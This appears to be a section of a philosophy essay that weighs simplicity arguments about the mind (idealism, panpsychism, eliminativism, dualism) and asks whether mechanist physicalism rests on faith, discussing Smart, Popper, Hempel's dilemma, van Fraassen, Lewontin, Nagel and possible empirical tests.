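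### Kastrup's universal mind

In *An Ontological Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* (2017), Bernardo Kastrup argues that idealism is more economical than physicalism. He points out that people know about everything through experience. A neurologist, for example, knows what a brain scan shows only by looking at it. Everyone therefore has to accept that experience exists, whereas matter outside all experience is a hypothesis. Kastrup calls physicalism "inflationary" for adding this matter, and thinks this would be justified only if we could not explain the facts without it.

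He wants to explain why experiences correlate with brain activity, why people seem to share one world, why this world follows laws regardless of what anyone wants, and why objects consist of tiny particles. He supposes that there is a single universal mind and that each living creature is a part of it cut off from the rest. He models this on dissociative identity disorder, a psychiatric condition in which one person seems to have several separate centres of awareness. He cites a 2015 report on a German woman, some of whose personalities said they were blind. When one of these was in control, her brain did not show the activity that normally accompanies sight, even though her eyes were open. The activity returned when a sighted personality took over.

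On this theory, the physical world is how the universal mind's thoughts appear to the parts of that mind that are cut off from them. A person's brain is how that person's experiences appear to someone else, which is why brain activity correlates with experience.

We learn about matter through experience, but that does not count against matter, just as seeing the moon by its light does not show that the moon is made of light. Kastrup's case therefore depends on whether his explanation is simpler. It has only one basic kind of thing, but it is less simple than this suggests. He compares the laws of nature to archetypes, the innate templates that some psychologists believe shape human thought. The universal mind would then need a template as exact as Coulomb's law, and others for the rest of basic physics. It would also need rules that physics does not need, to determine which parts of the mind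 split off and how the thoughts outside a creature produce the perceptions inside it. The German woman's case is weak evidence for such rules, because doctors have observed dissociation only in people with brains.

Chalmers, in *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, gives a clearer example of a theory that has only one basic kind of thing but is still very complicated. Phenomenalists hold that the physical world consists of the experiences people have or would have. A table looks one way from the door, slightly different from the window, and much the same tomorrow. Most of us explain all these appearances by a single table that causes them. Phenomenalists cannot, because they hold that the table just *is* the appearances, so each appearance becomes a separate basic fact. Kastrup avoids this problem because his universal mind causes the appearances, but to do so it needs about as much structure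 as the physical world it replaces.

### Goff's argument for panpsychism

The philosopher Philip Goff uses simplicity to argue that all matter has some form of experience. His argument in *The Case For Panpsychism* (2017) runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics tells us what matter does, but not what it is in itself.
2. Matter must be something in itself. Physicists describe mass by how it curves spacetime, and the curvature of spacetime by how it affects things with mass, so these descriptions only lead back to each other.
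3. The only matter whose inner nature we know anything about is our own brains, and their nature involves experience.
4. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter is like this too.

If Goff is right, an electron has an extremely basic kind of experience, and "mass" and "charge" are names for forms of experience that physicists know only by their effects. In *Are electrons conscious?* (Oxford University Press, 2017), he compares his reasoning to physicists' preference for Einstein's special relativity over Hendrik Lorentz's theory. Both theories fit the same observations, but Lorentz's includes a state of absolute rest that no experiment could detect.

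The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell objected that similar reasoning would show that all matter is alive. Goff replied in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018) that life consists in how a thing and its parts behave, so it could not be matter's inner nature. But he conceded that if experience also consists in what the brain does, his own argument fails for the same reason. The argument from simplicity therefore works only for people who already have good reason to reject materialism, and it is meant to show that panpsychism is the best remaining view.

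Taylor (2018), in *Is Panpsychism Simple?*, argues that panpsychism is no simpler than panprotopsychism, the view that matter's inner nature is not experience but something unknown that produces experience when combined in the right way. Goff, a panpsychist, thinks panprotopsychism is more mysterious than his own view. But he also has to explain how the tiny experiences of countless particles add up to one person's experience, which philosophers call the combination problem. He has suggested that each particle's experience has a further, unknown feature, or that the spatial relations between particles have a hidden nature that binds their experiences together. Taylor replies that either suggestion gives panpsychists as many unknowns as their rivals, in addition to the particles' experiences.

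Goff answers that under panpsychism we at least know something about every particle. Taylor compares this to guessing that a closed box contains a ball, on the grounds that we would then know something about the box's contents. We would know it only if the guess were true. Goff also suggested to him that we would reject a theory on which gravity stopped working in one part of the universe, so we should expect nature to be uniform. Taylor replies that we already have a well-supported theory on which gravity affects everything with mass, but no comparable theory about experience.

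These are good replies, but they do not help physicalists. Taylor recommends panprotopsychism, which also holds that physics leaves out the part of matter's nature that explains experience. *Measuring the simplicity of panpsychism* compares panpsychism with functionalism instead. It finds that a panpsychist who believes in only one basic kind of thing has a simpler account of what exists than a functionalist, but loses this advantage once we also count the concepts each theory leaves undefined.

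### Neutral monism and eliminativism

Neutral monists believe that the basic things are neither mental nor physical. William James thought that when someone looks at a tomato, the same patch of red belongs both to the tomato and to the person's mind, depending on which other things we group it with, just as a directory can list the same people by surname or by street. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism*, the view's main attraction for Bertrand Russell was the "immense simplification" it offered.

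Some critics suspect that a patch of red is an experience, which would make neutral monism a kind of idealism. Others think that Russell's basic events are physical. Even if the basic things are neutral, nobody has discovered the laws they follow, so we cannot tell whether the finished theory would be simpler than physics.

Eliminativism, which denies that experience exists, posits the least of all. An eliminativist accepts everything in physics and does not need a list of which brain processes are which experiences. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Rorty argued that people might stop believing in sensations, as they had with demons. People once thought that demons caused illness. When doctors found better explanations, they rejected demons altogether instead of concluding that demons were really germs.

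Eliminativism is a mechanistic view, so a mechanist could welcome its simplicity, but only by denying that burns hurt. (Illusionists do not go this far.) The comparison with demons is also questionable. People believed in demons to explain illness, but most people believe in pain because they have felt it. For them, pain is something to be explained, as illness was, rather than an explanation.

### What should we count?

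People who prefer simpler theories disagree about what makes a theory simple. One option is to count the individual things it posits. An adult's body contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms, so a panpsychist may have to believe in at least that many extra experiences per person. David Lewis thought that we should count only kinds of things, not individuals. The philosopher Daniel Nolan disagreed in 1997, using the example of the neutrino, which physicists had posited to account for energy that seemed to vanish in some radioactive decays. They supposed that one neutrino carried off the missing energy each time, not a hundred neutrinos with a hundredth of the energy each.

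We could also count only *basic* kinds. Baron and Tallant discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, in which one physicist posits 100 types of basic particle and another discovers that they all consist of 10 types of string. The second theory has 110 types in total, but it is obviously an improvement, and Schaffer concludes that only the basic types should count against it. Baron and Tallant reply that the second theory is better because it is deeper and more unified, which can outweigh its extra types.

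Smart cared most about basic laws. Other philosophers count the concepts that a theory leaves undefined. Their count is a less reliable guide to simplicity, because we can often choose which concepts to define. For instance, we can define "possible" as "not necessarily false", but a theory that leaves both "possible" and "necessary" undefined does not describe a more complicated world.

The table compares five views on each count. An asterisk marks an entry that philosophers dispute.

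| View | Individual things | All kinds | Basic kinds | Basic laws | Undefined concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Physical things | One | One | Physics | Physical concepts |
| Physicalism | Physical things, including experiences* | One, or two if experiences are not identical to brain processes* | One | Physics* | Physical concepts* |
| Property dualism | Physical things and their experiences | Two | Two | Physics and psychophysical laws | Physical concepts and experience |
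| Panpsychism | Physical things, with experiences in every particle | One or two* | One* | Physics and perhaps laws of combination* | Experience, physical concepts and perhaps combination* |
| Idealism (Kastrup's) | One mind and its experiences | One | One | Templates that match physics, and rules for splitting* | Experience and perhaps dissociation* |

Most of physicalism's entries depend on whether experiences are brain processes. The number of laws is disputed because Chalmers thinks the identities between experiences and brain processes are in effect basic laws. Mitchell, commenting on Goff's 2018 essay, proposed that brain states entail experiences even though we cannot reduce the qualities of experience to measurements of the brain. Goff replied that without an explanation, this entailment is a brute fact. If Chalmers and Goff are right, physicalism may need as many basic principles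 as property dualism does.

The number of undefined concepts a physicalist needs depends on how they explain the explanatory gap. Smart and Lewis hoped to define "pain" by its causes and effects, which would leave only physical and logical concepts undefined. Physicalists who say the gap is in our concepts have to accept that no such definition captures what we mean by "pain". They therefore need an extra undefined concept, though they deny that it stands for an extra thing.

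Panpsychism has one basic kind if mass and charge are themselves forms of experience, as Goff believes, but two if each particle has separate physical and felt properties. It needs laws of combination only if the particles' experiences do not add up to a person's experience by themselves. Kastrup would still need his rules for splitting even if, as he might say, they are just more of the mind's templates.

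Eliminativism is at least as simple as physicalism in every column. Physicalism is clearly simpler than property dualism only in its number of basic kinds, and idealism has equally few. There is no agreed way to weigh one column against another, so we cannot say how many extra laws are worth accepting to avoid an extra basic kind. None of these counts separates mechanists from organicists, because organicists also add nothing to the physical world.

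### When are other things equal?

Occam's razor applies only when other things are equal, and they are not equal if the simpler theory leaves out something it was supposed to explain. Similarly, a bus timetable that leaves out Sundays is shorter than a complete one, but that doesn't help someone who wants to travel on a Sunday. Baron and Tallant note that we can conclude from the razor only that a theory is better in one respect, not that it is better overall.

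Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. For eliminativism and property dualism, it gives

P(*E* | data) / P(*D* | data) = [P(*E*) / P(*D*)] × [P(data | *E*) / P(data | *D*)],

where *E* is eliminativism and *D* is property dualism. Suppose that eliminativism is 20 bits shorter and therefore starts out about a million times more probable. If the data include the fact that someone is in pain, P(data | *E*) is zero, because eliminativism implies that nobody is ever in pain. A million times zero is zero, and a saving of 200 bits would make no difference. But if the data include only the fact that people *say* they are in pain, both theories may predict this equally well, and eliminativism keeps its whole advantage.

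Physicalists accept that pain is among the data and say that a complete description of the brain already includes it. Property dualists think that we observe a felt quality, which no brain process could be. If so, physicalism fails in the same way as eliminativism, and its simplicity does not help it either. Goff supports the dualist's account of the data with a version of the Mary argument in which the neuroscientist is blind from birth. Mitchell agreed that words cannot convey what colours look like, but thought little followed except that the problem is hard.

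People who argue from simplicity usually decide what a theory has to explain before they apply the razor. Before Smart used it against dualism, he had rejected behaviourism for leaving out sensations. Goff rejects materialism because he thinks it leaves out the qualities of experience, and then uses the razor to choose panpsychism over dualism. Kastrup acknowledges that a step in his argument works only if the problem of explaining experience is fatal to physicalism. They all use the same principle but reach different conclusions, largely because they disagree about what needs explaining.

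According to Chalmers, disputes with people who think there is nothing to explain beyond what the brain does usually come down to intuition. He thinks the belief that there is something more rests on "a sort of observation", not on an argument. But scientists sometimes reject an observation because it conflicts with a good theory. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected a mistake, because relativity had passed so many tests, and the team later found a badly connected cable. An eliminativist can say that our belief in experience is a similar mistake. However, physicists could check the neutrinos' speed with other detectors, whereas each of us has only one way to check whether we are in pain. The eliminativist also has to explain why nearly everyone would believe so firmly in pain if there were no such thing,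 just as the faulty cable explained the neutrino result.

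## Why do critics call the mechanist premise an article of faith?

If Occam's razor cannot settle whether a theory must explain felt qualities, something else must account for how sure many mechanists are. Critics often say it is faith. Some mean that mechanists believe more than the evidence supports. Others mean that nobody can say exactly what mechanists believe, or that mechanists would keep believing it whatever scientists found. A mechanist could have one of these faults without the others.

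### What Smart confessed

Critics can quote a leading mechanist in their support. Early in his 1959 paper, Smart called the paragraph he had just written "largely a confession of faith". In it, he expected that scientists would one day explain human behaviour mechanistically. He found it "frankly unbelievable" that sensations should be the one thing physics could not cover. He could not believe in experiences that dangle from brain processes, or in the laws that would connect the two. If a philosophical argument seemed to show that such things existed, he "would suspect a catch in the argument".

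The phrase does not apply to the rest of the paper, where he answers objections to the claim that sensations are brain processes. He used it to explain why Wittgenstein's view appealed to him, not as a reason for others to agree. Even within the paragraph, he relied on more than faith. He extrapolated his expectation about behaviour from a trend in biology, and his doubts about psychophysical laws came from comparing them with the laws physicists had found.

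The remark about a catch sounds most like faith, because Smart was deciding to distrust arguments he had not yet heard. But this is often reasonable, because we can be surer that a conclusion is false than that every step leading to it is sound. Someone who sees a short proof that 1 equals 2, for example, assumes that one of the steps divides by zero, even before finding it. Arithmetic, however, is far better established than the claim that physics covers sensations. A dualist who is just as sure that her toothache is not a brain process can suspect a catch in Smart's argument for the same reason.

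### Popper's cheque

Karl Popper introduced the phrase "promissory materialism" in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with Eccles. In the section called *The New Promissory Materialism*, he criticized a narrower group than the phrase now suggests. He thought some materialists had retreated from the identity theory and accepted that materialism was not tenable for the time being. They predicted that, as brain research advanced, people would talk less about thoughts and feelings and more about brain processes, until talk of the mind survived only in history books, metaphors and jokes. The mind-body problem would then disappear, just as nobody now worries about how witches are related to the devil.

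Popper called this prophecy baseless. He said its supporters had not surveyed recent brain research and had ignored researchers such as Penfield, who started as an identity theorist and ended as a dualist. He also argued that a thing does not go away when people stop talking about it, just as we could not abolish cats or death by never mentioning them.

Popper then gave his opponents a better argument. Scientists have sometimes corrected well-tested statements after finding a deeper theory, so they might one day correct our statements about experience too. Experience would then, like witches, belong to a theory that people once accepted and later dropped. Popper agreed that this was possible, but he thought it showed only that any observation might be mistaken, which is equally a reason to doubt that elephants exist. He said that a materialist with nothing more to offer was writing "a cheque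 drawn against his future prospects".

This is a good reply to eliminativists, and so far their prediction about language has failed. People now talk about dopamine and adrenaline, but they still go to the dentist because a tooth hurts. The reply is much weaker against Smart, who thought aches were real and were brain processes, or against mechanists who expect neuroscientists to explain pain instead of discarding it.

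The biologist Rupert Sheldrake called materialism as a whole an article of faith in *The Credit Crunch for Materialism*, which he wrote for Edge during the financial crisis of 2008–09. He recalled private meetings in Cambridge in 1963 at which Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner told a few students that development and consciousness were the two major unsolved problems in biology. They expected to solve them within ten or perhaps twenty years, with Brenner working on development and Crick on consciousness. In Sheldrake's view both men failed, and materialists have relied ever since on the expectation that future discoveries will prove them right.

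Embryologists have now explained much of how embryos develop, including, in some detail, how a cell's position determines what it becomes, though this took longer than Brenner expected. Crick worked on consciousness until the day before he died in 2004, and researchers still have no agreed explanation of it.

### Is it wrong to rely on future science?

Mechanists usually reply that there is nothing irrational about credit. A bank lends to people who have repaid earlier loans, and extrapolating from a record of success is ordinary induction. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, and we had no other information to begin with, the probability that it will happen next time is

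(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If biologists had looked for mechanistic explanations of 20 puzzling abilities and found all 20, the rule would give the next search a 21/22 chance of success, or about 95%.

The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. Biologists have built their record by explaining what living things do, so it justifies confidence that they can explain what brains do. Nobody has yet explained an experience in a way that both mechanists and dualists accept, so mechanists have no similar record to support confidence about explaining experience.

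A promise is also worth more if it has a date. Koch bet that neuroscientists would find a signature of consciousness within 25 years, and he paid up when they had not. Someone who says only that science will explain experience eventually can never lose. Even so, an undated promise should become less credible as time passes. Suppose we start out thinking it 50% likely that there is a mechanistic explanation of experience to be found, and that if there is, scientists have a 10% chance of finding it in any decade. After six decades without success, the probability that it exists is

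(0.5 × 0.9⁶) / (0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5) ≈ 0.35.

If the chance of finding it were 2% a decade, the probability would fall only to 47%. The delay therefore counts heavily against mechanists who expected quick success, as Crick did, but hardly counts against those who always thought the problem would take centuries. It does not count against physicalists who think the explanatory gap lies in our concepts, because they never promised an explanation that would close the gap.

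### Which physics?

It may also be unclear what mechanists are promising when they say that a mind results from physical parts, because physicists have changed their opinions about what is physical. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that eighteenth-century physicists believed in caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. Their physics cannot be the standard for what counts as physical, and neither can today's, since it will probably change too.

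Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor turned this into a full dilemma in 1990, as Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) recount in *Hempel's Dilemma*. If "physical" means what present physics covers, physicalism is probably false, because present physics is incomplete. If it means what some future physics will cover, nobody knows what physicalism claims, and even a dualist might count as a physicalist.

In *Science, Materialism, and False Consciousness*, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1995) says that Smart had trouble with this dilemma. Smart defined materialism as the theory that nothing exists over and above the entities physicists postulate, including those of future and better theories. Van Fraassen replies that Smart had no idea what those future entities would be, so he did not know what he believed. The definition also implies that nothing exists at all if physicists keep replacing their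 theories forever and each theory's entities eventually turn out not to exist.

Smart tried to give materialism more content by ruling out emergent laws and properties. Van Fraassen answers that quantum physics already contains a clear example of holism, and no materialist gave up materialism because of it. When two particles are entangled, the state of the pair does not follow from the state of each. The same point applies to the mechanistic view. A mechanist has to count entanglement as part of how the parts are arranged, which is a broader sense of "arranged" than Descartes or La Mettrie would have expected.

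### A theory or an attitude?

Materialists have been making adjustments like this for centuries, and they always seem to know how. Gravity was not matter as Descartes understood it, but eighteenth-century materialists accepted it. Their successors accepted electromagnetic fields, and still accepted them after physicists abandoned the ether that was supposed to carry them. Van Fraassen asks what guided these decisions. It cannot have been the thesis that everything is material, because the decisions changed the content of that thesis.

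He concludes that materialism is a cluster of attitudes rather than a theory about what exists. These attitudes include strong deference to science about what exists and a readiness to believe that the science of the day is more or less complete. He says that materialists who mistake these attitudes for a theory have "false consciousness". He offers this as a diagnosis rather than a refutation, and he grants that the materialists of each period make some definite claims, which may turn out to be false.

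Other philosophers have since defended the idea that physicalism is an attitude. In Alyssa Ney's version, a physicalist is someone who undertakes to believe in exactly what physics says exists. Daniel Stoljar gives two counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001). The ancient Greek philosopher Democritus was a materialist, since he held that only atoms and empty space exist, but he had no science of physics to defer to. In the second example, physicists someday have to add irreducible minds to their theory. People who accepted the new theory would have the attitude Ney describes, but they would not be physicalists. This example, which comes from Ney herself, suggests that physicalism has some content, since we can describe a discovery that would make it false.

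### How physicalists answer the dilemma

Some physicalists think today's physics is adequate, at least for explaining brains. Physicists are mainly uncertain about such things as black holes, dark matter and the first moments of the universe. They understand the electrical and chemical processes in neurons far better. Smart argued this way in 1978, and David Lewis later did too. Firt and colleagues are less confident that future changes in physics will have no bearing on the mind. Still, this view gives mechanists the definite claim that known physical forces are enough to account for what happens in a brain.

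It works less well as a definition. Medieval scholars thought that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower gives it a quality called impetus. They were wrong, but Stoljar points out that a world in which stones did have impetus would still be physical. The meaning of "physical" therefore cannot depend on which physical theory is true.

Montero's definition of the physical as whatever is not fundamentally mental avoids this difficulty. Stoljar objects that the definition is too broad, because it would count plants that ran on a life force as physical, even though such a force would be neither mental nor physical. Mechanists can answer this objection more easily than other physicalists can, because they also require the laws to be general, which rules out a force that acts only in living things, whether or not it is mental. Stoljar also thinks that a property could be basic, mental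 and physical at once, which the definition rules out. A mechanist can accept ruling out such properties, since a world whose basic particles had experiences would be the world panpsychists believe in.

A more recent proposal defines a physical theory as one that uses only the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, causes and laws. Future theories would still have to meet this condition, so we would know something about them in advance. Stoljar replies that physicists also tell us about mass, energy and electrons, and he doubts that anyone could restate all of this in that vocabulary. Physicalists have another reason to be wary of the proposal, because it makes physics a description of pure structure, and Chalmers argues from that premise that physics leaves out experience.

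Firt and colleagues argue that the dilemma applies to any revisable theory that explains what we observe by a deeper structure. A dualist who posits souls or psychophysical laws offers such a theory. Any version available today is probably wrong, and nobody knows what a final version would contain. Dualists also need the word "physical" to say what the mind is not. Firt and colleagues do not try to solve the dilemma.

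The argument works against dualist theories, but it leaves dualists with one advantage. They can say that they know what a pain is from having had one, and that no theory will change this. Mechanists who define the physical as not fundamentally mental rely on the same knowledge, because they need to know what "mental" means to say what they are excluding.

### Lewontin's foot in the door

Critics who think that no discovery would change a materialist's mind often quote Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist at Harvard. In an essay for The New York Review of Books in January 1997, he wrote that scientists accept material explanations because of a prior commitment to materialism, not because their methods compel them to. He added that this commitment is absolute, "for we cannot allow a Divine Foot in the door".

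Lewontin was criticising a fellow materialist. His essay reviews *The Demon-Haunted World*, in which the astronomer Carl Sagan urged the public to give up belief in demons, astrology and alien abductions and adopt the scientific method. Lewontin thought the book flattered scientists. He complained that they promise cures they cannot deliver, that popular science writers make claims without evidence, and that researchers overlook results that do not fit their theories. He added that many scientific claims offend common sense. Physicists, for example, say that the pungent cheese he had eaten for lunch was made of tiny packets of energy with no taste or smell. Since scientists accept such claims anyway, he inferred that they must have taken sides beforehand.

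Lewontin also justified taking sides by arguing that anyone who appeals to an all-powerful God has to allow that the regularities of nature may break down at any moment. A chemist who took this possibility seriously could never tell whether a surprising result came from the chemicals or from a miracle. This is a reason to exclude arbitrary interventions, but not everything non-physical. A psychophysical law would be one more regularity, and chemists could carry on as before. So even if Lewontin was right, his argument does not help mechanists against property dualists.

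Lewontin is an odd spokesman for mechanism, since his views are closer to the organicists' than to Smart's. Science for the People's *Richard Lewontin as Master Dialectician* describes how he and the ecologist Richard Levins developed their own version of the dialectical thinking of Marx and Engels. They held that parts and wholes shape each other, and they criticised biologists who try to explain organisms from the parts alone.

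His remark still circulates among critics of materialism. An article published by Mind Matters (2021), a website of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, called it a "remarkable confession". A later one, Mind Matters' *Dogmatic Materialism Is a Damaging Attitude for Science* (2025), presents Lewontin as treating science as an instrument of materialism. According to its subheading, he "seemed certain that epigenetics should be definitively rejected". (Epigenetics is the study of lasting changes in how cells use their genes, some of which parents can pass on.)

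In the essay, however, Lewontin complained that geneticists had ignored inherited effects of the environment. Respectable researchers described such effects in the 1930s, but geneticists discarded their reports because the accepted theory left no room for them. The example does support the critic's wider worry, because it shows scientists neglecting evidence for the sake of a theory. But biologists later returned to the subject and traced some inherited effects to chemical marks on DNA and to small RNA molecules, so they changed their minds about heredity without having to give up materialism.

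### Nagel's complaint

The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a similar accusation, and as an atheist he has no religious motive for it. In *The Last Word* (1997), he admitted that he hopes there is no God and suggested that fear of religion motivates much of the enthusiasm for explaining everything by physics and evolution. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he wrote that almost everyone in secular culture has been "browbeaten into regarding the reductive research program as sacrosanct".

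In the later book, Nagel also pointed out that conscious animals are products of evolution. If their experience is not physical, he argued, a theory of evolution that mentions only physical causes cannot fully explain them, so it is incomplete even as biology. He suggested that there may be laws of nature that favour the development of life and mind, though he did not say what they are.

Physicalists reject the argument's starting point, that experience is not physical. Nagel also thought that a satisfying explanation of consciousness would have to show that its appearance was not just an accident. Sober replied in a review that scientists can explain how a remarkable thing came about without showing that it was likely. People on both sides also have motives for their views. Some may believe in a soul partly because they fear death, and others may reject souls partly because they dislike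 churches, but neither motive is evidence about whether souls exist.

### A method and a belief

Lewontin conflated methodological naturalism, the idea that the methods of the physical sciences are our best way to understand the world, with physicalism, a belief about what the world contains. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* distinguishes the two. A scientist can use these methods without being a physicalist. Eccles, for example, spent his career looking for physical processes in nerve cells and believed in an immaterial mind throughout.

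Some defenders of science say that it is limited to natural explanations by definition. Eugenie Scott, who led an American organisation opposed to the teaching of creationism, argued that scientists cannot consider supernatural explanations because no experimenter can control what an all-powerful God does. The biologist Jerry Coyne, once Lewontin's doctoral student, disagrees with both Scott and Lewontin in a passage reproduced in Sandwalk's *Jerry Coyne on Lewontin and methodological naturalism* (2015). He thinks scientists could let the divine foot in, but "we've never seen the Foot". He says that if healing through prayer, accurate prophecies or memories of past lives turned up regularly and credibly, scientists might have to give up purely natural explanations.

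Van Fraassen also denies that an unorthodox hypothesis could bring science to a halt. He imagines biologists who accept that horses did not evolve but appeared suddenly. They would still have all their usual questions, such as how many horses appeared, whether they were foals or adults, what happened to the air where they now stood, and whether the total momentum stayed the same. Anyone who took the hypothesis seriously would have an enormous amount of research to do.

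The critics do have a good point about the method. If a neuron fires without any recorded input, a physiologist will look for an input that the electrodes missed. Researchers who always look for another physical cause will never report that there is none, so the absence of such reports is poor evidence for mechanism.

But a method like this can fail visibly. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifted about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier, who had successfully predicted Neptune, proposed another unseen planet. Observers searched for decades without finding it, and the discrepancy stayed in their records until Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. If minds affect brains in some non-physical way, physiologists' records should eventually contain a similarly persistent discrepancy.

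### What would count against mechanism?

Several possible findings would be evidence against the mechanistic view, and researchers have already looked for some of them.

- **Neurons that respond to a state of mind.** If an intention made certain neurons fire more often while every physical influence on them stayed the same, as Eccles supposed, causal closure would be false. Nobody has yet been able to check this.
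- **Perception without a working brain.** In 2023 Sam Parnia and colleagues reported on hospital patients whose hearts had stopped. During resuscitation, a tablet near the patient's head displayed images and headphones played recorded words. None of the 28 survivors they interviewed could identify the images. One identified the words, but some patients' brains had shown near-normal electrical activity during resuscitation.
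- **Knowledge of the future.** Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues, also in 2023, repeated a well-known experiment in which people seemed to guess which of two curtains a computer would later choose. Believers and sceptics had agreed on the design. In almost 38,000 guesses, participants were right 49.89% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.
- **Prayer that heals strangers.** Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial in 2006 with 1,802 heart-surgery patients. Among those who did not know whether anyone was praying for them, 52% of the patients who received prayers had complications, compared with 51% of those who did not.
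- **A law that holds only in living things.** Driesch's entelechy would have obeyed one. Physiologists have found none.

A positive result would not automatically refute mechanism, because mechanists could adjust their view as van Fraassen describes. If people really could guess hidden cards, a physicalist might propose an undiscovered signal. Further experiments could test this by varying physical conditions such as distance or shielding, which should affect an ordinary signal. If success depended only on what the card meant to the guesser, and on nothing physical about the card or its surroundings, it would be very hard to deny that something fundamentally mental was at work. The accusation of faith is fair against a mechanist who would call any result physical, but not against one who says beforehand which results would refute mechanism.

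None of these findings would help decide between Smart and the epiphenomenalist, who agree about everything measurable. The critics are right that no experiment could make a mechanist give way on the narrow question of whether a pain is something more than a brain process, though the same is true of the epiphenomenalist.

### Do dualists have articles of faith?

Dualists also believe things that go beyond their evidence. Those who argue from zombies trust that what we can coherently conceive is possible. Those who say that physics will never explain pain are predicting what future science will find, as Crick was. Chalmers is also relying on future discoveries when he hopes for a fundamental theory of consciousness in a century or two, since no dualist has yet stated a precise psychophysical law and confirmed it by experiment.

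Dualists have also adjusted their view in the way van Fraassen says materialists do. Descartes thought that conversation and general reasoning required a soul. Most present-day dualists attribute both to the brain and claim only that the felt quality of experience is non-physical, which is much harder to test.

Some opponents of mechanism rely on predictions about machines. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), Smith, Smith and Stocks argue that mechanism is false, or at least unjustified, partly because the AI systems of the time failed at simple puzzles. One system could make 100 correct moves in a disc-stacking puzzle but went wrong after four or five in an easier river-crossing puzzle. That part of their case looks weak now that a mathematician working with an AI system has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their main target is the theory that thinking is computation, which a mechanist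 does not have to hold.

In *Giving Dualism Its Due*, William Lycan writes that he has been a materialist about the mind for forty years and cannot take dualism very seriously. But when he went back over the standard objections to substance dualism, including the objection that a soul could not interact with a body, he found that dualists had credible answers to all of them. He says his materialism "has never wavered", even though he no longer thinks the arguments favour it. He thinks the arguments for dualism fail as well.
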